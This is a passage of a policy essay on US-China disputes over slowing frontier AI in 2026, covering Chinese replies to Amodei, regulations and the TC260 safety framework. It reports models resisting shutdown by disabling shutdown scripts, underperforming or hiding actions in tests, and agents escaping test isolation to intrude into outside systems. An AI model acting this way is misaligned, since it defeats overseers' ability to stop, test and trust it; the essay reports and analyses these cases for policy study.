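The weaker version, even if right, is a poor reason to reject a slowdown. If companies will not restrain themselves, governments have to set the rule for all of them, as Amodei himself concluded when he proposed legislation in November. Ma's reasoning would apply equally to Chinese companies, which have competitors at home and abroad. Anyone who accepted it and worried about loss of control would have to ask Beijing to regulate the speed of development, but none of the experts Qi quoted did.

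### A framework without China

*China Daily* is right that a global safety framework without China is "not quite global", but that complaint does not fairly describe Amodei's whole essay. The third step is an attempt to include China, and Amodei also wrote that the steps did not need to happen strictly in order.

He divided cooperation with Beijing into four levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. In between, Kumari lists tests for acute risks, a global standards body and perhaps a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought a broad agreement to slow AI would be much harder than the others because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat. Any agreement would need strong verification, or would have to be so limited that cheating could not give either side an existential military advantage.

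The commentary makes a stronger case about the order of the steps. If companies in democratic countries write the common standards in the second step, then in the third China joins an institution that others have designed. Chinese diplomats have objected to this kind of arrangement for years, and Xi's own proposals put the UN at the centre. Amodei would probably answer that a coalition can move faster than the UN, but that would be unlikely to reassure a Chinese official.

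Non-Chinese critics made a similar point about tone. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, wrote to *The Straits Times* that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after calling it authoritarian and a grave danger (*Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*). He thought the two sides might more easily agree on what both stood to lose. Bauschard added that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and tempt it to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI. He also noted that Amodei feared AI might escape human control, yet assumed in discussing China that the same systems would keep obeying governments.

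Verification would remain the hardest obstacle even if China were included. Amodei modelled a speed limit on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors would have to work inside data centres in Hangzhou as well as in California, and neither government had offered that access.

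The same article describes a model of such a race, built by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has two players and four quantities: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and the uncertainty about whether there is any prize. Depending on the values, the players end up in one of four situations.

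- Both sides pause.
- Both sides race.
- Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake.

Amodei fears that the leader will pause while the laggard continues at full speed. According to the article, this situation ends in the model when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse, but not when its chip supply is cut. The model leaves out a great deal, and chips presumably affect the capability gap, one of its four quantities. But if the result holds even roughly, Chinese scientists who persuade their officials that loss of control is a real danger would do more to make an American slowdown safe than export controls would. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" has the opposite effect, because it implies to both governments that the prize is worth almost any risk.

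### Objections to the controls and objections to slowing

The September replies contain many objections to the controls and to American motives, and very few to slower development.

| Reply | Date in 2026 | Speaks for | Against the controls or motives | Against slowing as such |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry, Guo Jiakun | 14 September | The government | Implied, in "confrontation" | Possibly, in "fear-mongering" |
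| *Global Times* editorial | By 14 September | The newspaper | Yes | None reported |
| Xiang, Xiao and Liu in *Global Times* | 14 September | Themselves | Yes | None reported |
| *China Daily* commentary | Probably mid-September | The newspaper | Yes | None reported |
| Ma, Li and Zhou in *Global Times* | 16 September | Themselves | Yes | Ma doubts it will happen; Li calls the stated risks a pretext |

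The *Global Times* editorial drew most of its material from Amodei's points about chips, distillation and the wish for a larger lead. *China Daily* could still have complained about the club if he had left these out, because the companies would have coordinated without their Chinese competitors. Ma's doubts and Guo's answer did not depend on these points either.

None of the replies contained a counter-offer either. If Beijing had objected only to the controls, it might have offered to discuss a mutual slowdown once Washington dropped them. Such an offer would have carried little risk, since Trump had already ruled out slowing down, and it would have put the Americans on the defensive. Beijing may have had ordinary diplomatic reasons for not making one, such as the approaching summit between Xi and Trump, but the lack of an offer makes it harder to believe that the controls were the only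 obstacle.

*China Daily* had treated earlier appeals of this kind more favourably. In February it printed Zeng Yi's wish to slow down "a bit", from an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, with only a routine disclaimer. In April 2023 it had endorsed the American pause letter. Neither appeal asked for export controls, which may explain the difference.

The comparison is suggestive, but the two cases differed in too many other ways. Zeng is Chinese, recommended several of Xi's initiatives and was talking about a superintelligence that did not exist. Amodei runs a foreign competitor, called a Chinese lead a grave danger and wanted to slow the models that companies were building at the time. The interview also gave the guest's own opinion, while the September piece commented on somebody else's. And by 2026, unlike in 2023, Chinese developers were close enough to the frontier to have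 something to lose from a slowdown, which could explain the colder reception even if Amodei had never mentioned chips. A better test would be how the same newspapers treated a Chinese scientist's appeal to slow the training of current models.

### The US-China dialogue and the incident channel

According to a report in The Straits Times on 14 September, the Chinese and American governments planned to discuss the risks of frontier AI that month, and the issue could come up when Xi met Trump on 24 September. They had held their first dialogue on AI two years earlier, under President Biden.

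After the summit in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. The American side called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November.

The incident channel came closest to a practical safety measure of anything the two governments said about AI that autumn. It resembles the emergency response in Chinese official texts much more than it resembles pacing, because one government tells the other when something has gone wrong and neither has to train fewer or weaker models. Amodei applauded it in his November essay, making it one of the few measures that he and Beijing both supported.

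Nobody has said publicly what would count as an incident. Suppose AI agents being tested by a laboratory in Hangzhou broke into an American company's servers without instructions, much as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The Chinese side might see an embarrassing test failure at a private company, while the Americans, seeing an intrusion from a Chinese address, might suspect an attack by the Chinese state. A prompt message through the channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding, but only if the two sides had already agreed that this kind of event required one and the laboratory told the Chinese government in time.

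By early December the status of both arrangements was unclear, according to The Free Press Journal, which was relaying the *South China Morning Post*. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November. Lower-ranking officials could have met without announcing it, so the arrangements may not have lapsed. But if the governments had opened a working channel, they would have had good reason to announce it at a summit China was hosting.

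### "Development is paramount"

On 30 November Amodei and Altman published new essays, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. In his, Amodei proposed a law that would include waiting periods before a new model could help build the next one. Two days later the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum met at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which hosted it with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. A panel of senior Chinese advisers there discussed the American proposals.

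Xinhua, the state news agency, left the dispute out of its report that evening and quoted the opening speeches instead. Harry Shum, who chairs the Hong Kong university's council, said that the question about AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do, and wanted clear laws and practical standards. The omission probably has no political meaning, because agency reports of such events often contain little besides the opening speeches. The account of the panel comes from the *South China Morning Post* of 3 December, which several outlets summarised.

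Gao Wen was the bluntest speaker. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI, and lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao said "Development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulators to focus on making systems trustworthy.

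Gao ranked development above everything else, whereas Zeng had put safety first in February. Both prominent scholars had been able to depart publicly from the official formula of coordinating development and security. Gao's position was closer to what China was doing in practice, and he had better access to the leadership, but he was giving his opinion as a panellist and it did not change the formula.

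Gao also made an exception. According to The Free Press Journal, he would aim any restrictions at AI that might exceed what its designers intended or change its own goals unprompted, which amounts to a red line. A coding assistant that trained a better version of itself without permission, like the model in the earlier Beijing laboratory example, would surely have gone beyond its design limits, so Gao's rule would let a regulator stop it. Amodei's waiting period would also apply to a model that had behaved perfectly, because it depends on how capable the model is. Both men were worried about AI that changes AI, but Gao wanted to wait for a sign of trouble in a particular system, while Amodei thought the process itself needed a speed limit.

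Gong Ke, the head of an AI strategy institute whom *Global Times* had interviewed in July, objected to company heads setting the pace. He thought it should depend on evidence and market forces rather than on powerful people with vested interests. He said AI is an engineering system that humans build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He cited civil aviation as an example of combining strict safety rules with continued innovation, and called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

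The aviation comparison implies stronger regulatory powers than Gong seems to have intended. Regulators must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines may carry passengers in it, and they can ground every aircraft of one type. China's regulator was the first national authority to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, after its second fatal crash. An AI regulator with the same powers could hold back a new model for months and order companies to switch off an existing one everywhere. Aircraft makers can keep designing under such rules, so this would not be a pause in research, but the difference would be slight for a developer whose model failed certification.

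Aviation regulators also developed their rules by learning from crashes, each terrible but limited. Mandatory reports of small AI incidents would help regulators learn in the same way, and this is the part of Gong's proposal that a government could adopt most quickly. He wanted Washington and Beijing to start by using their new channel to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each side must report. But such reports would be of little use if the first serious loss of control were irreversible. People who want to slow AI development argue that this could happen, and Gong's remark that AI is only engineering does not refute their argument, because engineers also build things they fail to control.

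News sites ran headlines about "China's AI experts" rejecting a slowdown, which makes the panel's view sound like a general verdict. Gao and Gong signed none of the first four IDAIS statements, so they were not reversing earlier support for strong limits. Xue Lan, the moderator, is the one with a record of signing appeals, including the 2025 red lines call.

Xue said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, and the panel reportedly agreed that the industry was dealing with it. According to DonanımHaber, he put more weight on how models behave than on slowing development, which is consistent with his preference for quick, flexible regulation. But he warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it (The Free Press Journal).

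This warning is a problem for Gao's exception. To restrict only the dangerous systems, a regulator needs some way to identify them, and if Xue is right, the developer may find out only after the system has rewritten its goals. The regulator would then need to test models repeatedly during training and stop a run whenever the results were unclear. Otherwise it would have to accept that some systems will become dangerous before anyone notices, or slow all of them down, as Amodei proposed.

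## Chinese rules on frontier AI, and rival readings of Beijing's intentions

Gao Wen's exception for AI that changes its own goals would work only if an authority could identify such a system and stop it. No Chinese rule is known to cap the size or capability of a training run, and the binding rules on AI mostly apply once a company offers a service to the public. Official guidance describes loss of control in more detail each year, but it is not binding, so regulators cannot use it to stop a training run.

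### Rules that begin at release

The Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies issued binding interim measures in July 2023 on generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service can sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. If a provider refuses to correct a breach, or the breach is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

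Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The April 2023 draft had no such exclusion, so regulators narrowed the rules within months of the pause letter. The exclusion lets a company use an unreleased model to build its successor, a step that Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay.

The measures regulate some aspects of training. For example, providers must use lawfully sourced data, and if their model produces illegal content, they must fix the problem. The measures suggest further training as a way to do this. The regulators were concerned with content, personal data and discrimination, and did not mention loss of control.

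The Cybersecurity Law ranks above the measures as legislation. An amended version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Its new article on AI puts no binding duties on developers. The authorities can suspend a company's business if it seriously neglects the security of its networks. They could use that power after an AI system had caused a breach, but it does not let them decide whether the company may train a model.

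One set of binding rules does apply to unreleased work. Since December 2023, the science ministry's measures on ethics review have required institutions to review sensitive research, including some AI research. An institution's ethics committee can suspend or end a project it has approved. Outside experts must also examine a few kinds of work, including algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion, a category that could include large language models. But the measures set no capability threshold, and a company's own committee would have to be willing to halt its most valuable project.

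### Three editions of the safety framework

Chinese regulators address loss of control of AI mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and has published a new edition every September since 2024.

The first edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 9 September 2024 to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The framework says future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and could then compete with humans for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, calls this China's first explicit loss-of-control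 scenario.

The 2025 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework added the possibility that AI could make a sudden leap in intelligence before it began to acquire resources. It also introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website later linked to threats to human survival. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the edition also introduced principles for grading risks.

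TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, but it must have taken far longer than that to write. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists research institutes and companies among the contributors. The new edition no longer treats the problem as one for the future. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, and that whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control needs "attention and vigilance".

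The section on flaws in models includes a box on behaviour that industry has reported:

- Some models refused to shut down when told to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish their task.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.
- Models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems.

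The drafters named no companies, but the last item closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. They concluded that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust. Their official document thus describes the problem with Zhang Jun's stop button and with any red line that depends on testing.

The same document firmly favours development. Its general principle makes innovation the "first priority", close to Gao's "Development is paramount", while describing the prevention of risk as the starting point and the goal. It recommends an accommodating attitude to research, with room for mistakes in regulatory "sandboxes", where companies try out new technology under supervision. It also calls for prompt but unspecified measures against dangers to human survival, and for research towards shared guidelines on catastrophic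 AI risk.

The drafters acknowledged that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot update every copy. Fu Ying had not acknowledged the second weakness in Paris. The drafters also criticised closed models, because outsiders cannot easily audit them. Their list of risks includes both models that refuse to shut down and foreign export controls, such as America's, which they considered a danger to the chip supply.

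The framework has little legal force. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the state broadcaster's interviewer described it as guidance rather than mandatory law, and the legal scholar Wen Yuheng replied that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. TC260's guidance has become a practical requirement before. In 2024 the committee issued a technical document on the security of generative AI, and companies then had to measure their services against it when they registered them. That requirement again applied at release.

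According to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies assess themselves and bear the main responsibility for the checks, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. A regulator that wanted to stop a dangerous model would depend on these tests, but Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical support centre, acknowledged that China urgently needed more regular professional testing, including of models' safety guardrails.

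### Agents and the planned law

Regulators have gone further with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over decisions. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

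China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the world's first. The standard may matter more than the framework, because Chinese law forbids producing, selling or providing products and services that fail a mandatory standard. Whether it would cover a model that a company keeps for internal use depends on how the drafters define an agent and whether they count an internal tool as a product.

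The comprehensive AI law has moved slowly, although officials keep promising to speed it up. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on legislation to encourage innovation while guarding against risks (Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026)). In its legislative plan of 11 May, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", but none of the 14 draft laws due to go to the legislature was about AI, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

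The vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, repeated the promise on 27 May, according to Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026). In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating *research* into broader legislation, which sounds closer to its March position than to its May one. On 4 November, the day after a planning commission press conference, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. It also noted that China still had no national AI law, which was still the case when the Hong Kong forum met in December.

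The law's slow progress is weak evidence of Beijing's view on a pause, because large laws often take years and officials may disagree about data, copyright or liability. Officials have consistently presented the law as a way to support the healthy development of AI, which suggests that this is its emphasis. None has publicly promised a limit on training.

### Voluntary limits

The strictest Chinese text is also one that no company has to follow. The risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 divides the results of tests into three zones:

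- In the green zone, a developer can deploy the model and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and should control deployment.
- In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

Of these texts, only the framework ties a halt in development to a dangerous capability. None of the 18 models the researchers tested was in the red zone, so the rule did not yet require anyone to stop. No model had even reached the early-warning line for uncontrolled AI research, though the tests came before the self-acceleration that TC260 described in 2026.

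Chinese companies have made milder joint promises. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology led work on an updated set of industry safety commitments, which the China AI Safety and Development Association presented at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports that the update added frontier risks and international cooperation to the December 2024 commitments. The academy planned to follow up with disclosure and testing. If it published the results, a company that broke its promises would face some embarrassment at most.

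| Text | Legal force | On loss of control | What it can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures, 2023 | Binding | Nothing | Public services |
| Ethics review measures, 2023 | Binding | No specific threshold | Research projects, by decision of the institution's own committee |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 | Guidance | AI might one day compete with humans for control | Nothing by itself |
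| Framework 2.0, 2025 | Guidance | A sudden leap in intelligence; a principle of preventing loss of control | Nothing by itself |
| Framework 3.0, 2026 | Guidance | Self-acceleration, refusal to shut down, deception in tests | Nothing by itself |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended from 2026 | Binding | General oversight of AI risks | A company's business, after serious breaches of network security |
| Agent policy, May 2026 | Government policy; mandatory standard still in draft | "Operational loss of control" | Improper actions by agents |
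| Comprehensive AI law | None yet | Unknown | Unknown |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, 2025 | Voluntary | Thresholds for self-replication, deception and AI research | Development and deployment, if the developer complies |

### An unreleased model that passes the wrong test

Suppose a private company in Shenzhen finishes training a model in December 2026. Before deciding whether to release it, the engineers give it a copy of the company's training code and ask it to produce a stronger successor without help. They expect it to fail, because the company's internal safety policy assumes it can't do this. The model succeeds while following its instructions and staying on the test cluster, so it has not misbehaved.

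The interim measures do not apply, because the company has offered nothing to the public. It could immediately use the model for its own research and they still would not apply. Framework 3.0 applies loosely, since TC260 meant it to cover development as well as use. But the box in the framework describes disobedience, deception and escape, and this model followed its instructions. The preface is closer to the case, but it recommends only vigilance. A regulator could cite the framework when criticising the company, but could not punish it for ignoring guidance.

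The agent policy fits better if the engineers now let the model run experiments on its own. They would need to be able to interrupt it and undo its work. If they can, the policy gives nobody a reason to stop the project, because people still control each run, even though the company may be several rounds into self-improvement by spring.

The Shanghai framework would give the clearest instruction to stop, if the company had adopted it and the test result fell in the red zone. The model's ability would also cross the 2024 Beijing red lines, but those are a non-binding statement by scientists. If the ethics committee had reviewed the project, it could legally suspend it, but its members would be deciding whether to shelve their employer's best model.

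The company's own managers are the people most clearly able to order a stop. Officials could also order one, even without a specific rule. The Cyberspace Administration can summon executives, and a private company would find it very hard to refuse an instruction backed by the leadership. In July 2021, a few days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. But Didi had millions of customers and a public product to remove, while the Shenzhen company has a file on a server, and nothing in the interim measures or the framework obliges it to tell the regulator about the test.

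The difficulty would grow if the company released the model. A chatbot would have to go through the usual assessment, but officials mostly check what chatbots say and might never test for self-improvement. The company might instead post the model online for anyone to download. Legal scholars writing in *Science* in 2025 described China's rules as exempting open-source models, so this kind of release might face less scrutiny even though the company could never reverse it.

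Something like this has already happened to a Chinese developer. In August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. The institute, an outside tester, found the problem only after the model was available to download. No Chinese order to withdraw or retrain it is known.

China has no power to halt training, and the United States has a similar gap. Tanner and colleagues report that an order President Trump signed in June lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but only if the developer agrees, and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. The lack of a Chinese power to halt training is therefore weak evidence that Beijing is unusually reckless, and better evidence that no part of the Chinese state has yet turned its concern about control into a limit on developers.

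### Sorting the institute's quotations

The American institute MIRI interprets the Chinese record optimistically. MIRI wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, and says its memo shows a Chinese "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". The memo's 13 October update has thirteen entries, adds Framework 3.0 and gives the correct founding date for the China AI Safety and Development Association. It also treats Xi Jinping's July speech slightly more carefully, quoting it without MIRI's earlier description of it as a warning "that AI could escape human control".

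Some entries contain more than one kind of statement, so they appear twice below.

| Subject | Statements in the memo |
|---|---|
| Governance: institutions, rules and cooperation | Xi on a global framework; Ding Xuexiang on competition and UN rules; Li Qiang on a global framework; the foreign ministry's 2023 initiative and 2025 plan; the Bletchley Declaration; the association's description of itself; Xue Lan on fragmented agreements; Xiao Qian on trust between the two countries |
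| Control: keeping hold of AI, or the danger of failing to | Xi on human control; Xi and Biden on nuclear weapons; TC260 on self-acceleration; Zhang Jun on the stop button; Andrew Yao on deceptive models; Zeng Yi on extinction and on superintelligence |
| Stopping: halting or forbidding development | Zeng's signature on the pause letter |

The governance statements support MIRI's literal claim that China is willing to talk, but a government that wants influence over the rules would also make such statements. Tanner and colleagues describe the planned World AI Cooperation Organization as part of China's ambition to build an alternative set of institutions. The two motives are compatible, since a state can seek influence through an institution and still keep the agreements it makes there. However, these quotations do not specify what the rules should forbid, and Beijing could agree to many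 rules that would not slow any laboratory's work.

The names on the list predict little about responses to particular proposals, as Xiao Qian's case shows. In April 2025 she argued for rebuilding trust so that the two countries could address existential risks. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September 2026, she pointed out that his company competed with Chinese models. The two statements are compatible, but the first was a poor basis for expecting her to sympathize with Amodei's plan.

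The statements about control are MIRI's best evidence, because they show that some Chinese officials worry about the same behaviour as Western safety researchers. The TC260 passage is especially strong because it is official, specific and about AI that already exists. MIRI could have strengthened its case by also quoting the principle on dangers to human survival. Before that principle was issued, scientists such as Zeng and Yao spoke of human survival in the memo's Chinese sources, while officials used milder language.

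But the memo omits the framework's "first priority", which is innovation. Someone who read only the preface might expect its drafters to favour a slowdown, although the next section calls for an accommodating attitude to research. MIRI's selection is fair evidence that Beijing sees a danger, but much weaker evidence of what it would give up to avoid it.

Only Zeng's signature belongs to the last group, and even Zhang's stop button was for use at critical moments. MIRI could also have included Zeng's remarks about stopping superintelligence at the Sanders panel, which it quotes, and Yao's October 2025 signature on the call for a prohibition, but everyone in the group would still have been a scientist. MIRI doesn't claim that Beijing has asked for a halt, though readers could easily infer one from a long list of alarming quotations set beside MIRI's well-known position.

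### The economic reading

Some analysts, including Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, stress that Beijing sees AI as an economic tool and expects to catch up. Vedomosti's *Китай отверг призывы американских разработчиков замедлить развитие ИИ*, relaying Bloomberg, similarly reports that Beijing regards AI as important for growth and for its rivalry with Washington, shows no readiness to slow down voluntarily, and fears that the United States will use safety to justify new restrictions.

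The government's actions at home support this reading. On 16 October Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting on the "AI Plus" initiative, which promotes the use of AI across industry. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) reports that the meeting called for more computing capacity, better data, new algorithms and more practical applications, to turn AI into "real productive forces". Safety came last, with the usual formula about coordinating development and security and a call for more risk assessment. TC260 had warned about self-accelerating AI a month earlier, but nothing in the summary suggests that the warning changed the cabinet's plans.

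On 15 September, the day after his remark about fear-mongering, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry answered another question about the alarm in the American industry. According to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026), he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and cited Framework 3.0, released the previous day. This reply was more serious than his first and fits MIRI's account of shared concern. But he presented the danger as a reason for safeguards and global governance, and did not address the speed of AI development.

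The two readings conflict less than they seem to. A government that wants AI in power stations, hospitals and factories has an economic interest in keeping it under control, so it would warn about disobedient models while still pushing companies to build better ones. Beijing's statements about control are expected under either reading, so they cannot show which is right.

A South Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, also distinguishes the two countries' views, arguing that Americans fear technology escaping human control while the Chinese fear it escaping the order of state and society. That explains why Framework 3.0 covers illegal information and export controls as well as catastrophe. But the contrast is too sharp, because the framework also discusses models that disable their shutdown scripts, which is a clear case of technology escaping human control. Tse's view that experts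 in both countries largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently fits the text better.

The economic reading also leaves unclear whether Beijing would accept a halt. It could accept a freeze at the frontier fairly easily if it mainly wants to spread existing AI through the economy, but it would have much more to lose if it expects to overtake the United States, because a freeze would fix China in second place. The UN's scientific panel estimates that China has about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against about 75% for the United States. Given that gap, a Chinese planner might welcome a limit on American training, or fear a limit that arrived before China had built more data centres.

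Analysts on the two sides are also partly answering different questions. Bloomberg's account concerns whether China would slow down on its own, and the evidence against that is strong. MIRI's case depends on China accepting a halt that also binds the United States. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether it would, because neither government has proposed one.

The economic reading is more convincing so far on a general halt. Whenever Chinese officials instructed industry on the subject in 2026, they asked for more capable AI as well as safer AI, and the only person in MIRI's memo who supported a pause was a scientist. But MIRI's optimism is reasonable for narrower measures, such as shutdown controls, tests for deception and notices of incidents, because Chinese regulators are already working on some of them for their own purposes.

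A draft of the AI law could shift this balance. If it keeps the exclusion for models not offered to the public, the Shenzhen company will remain exempt until it releases one. If it requires developers to report dangerous test results and lets a regulator suspend training, Beijing will have made a real sacrifice to keep control, which none of the quotations in the memo required of it.
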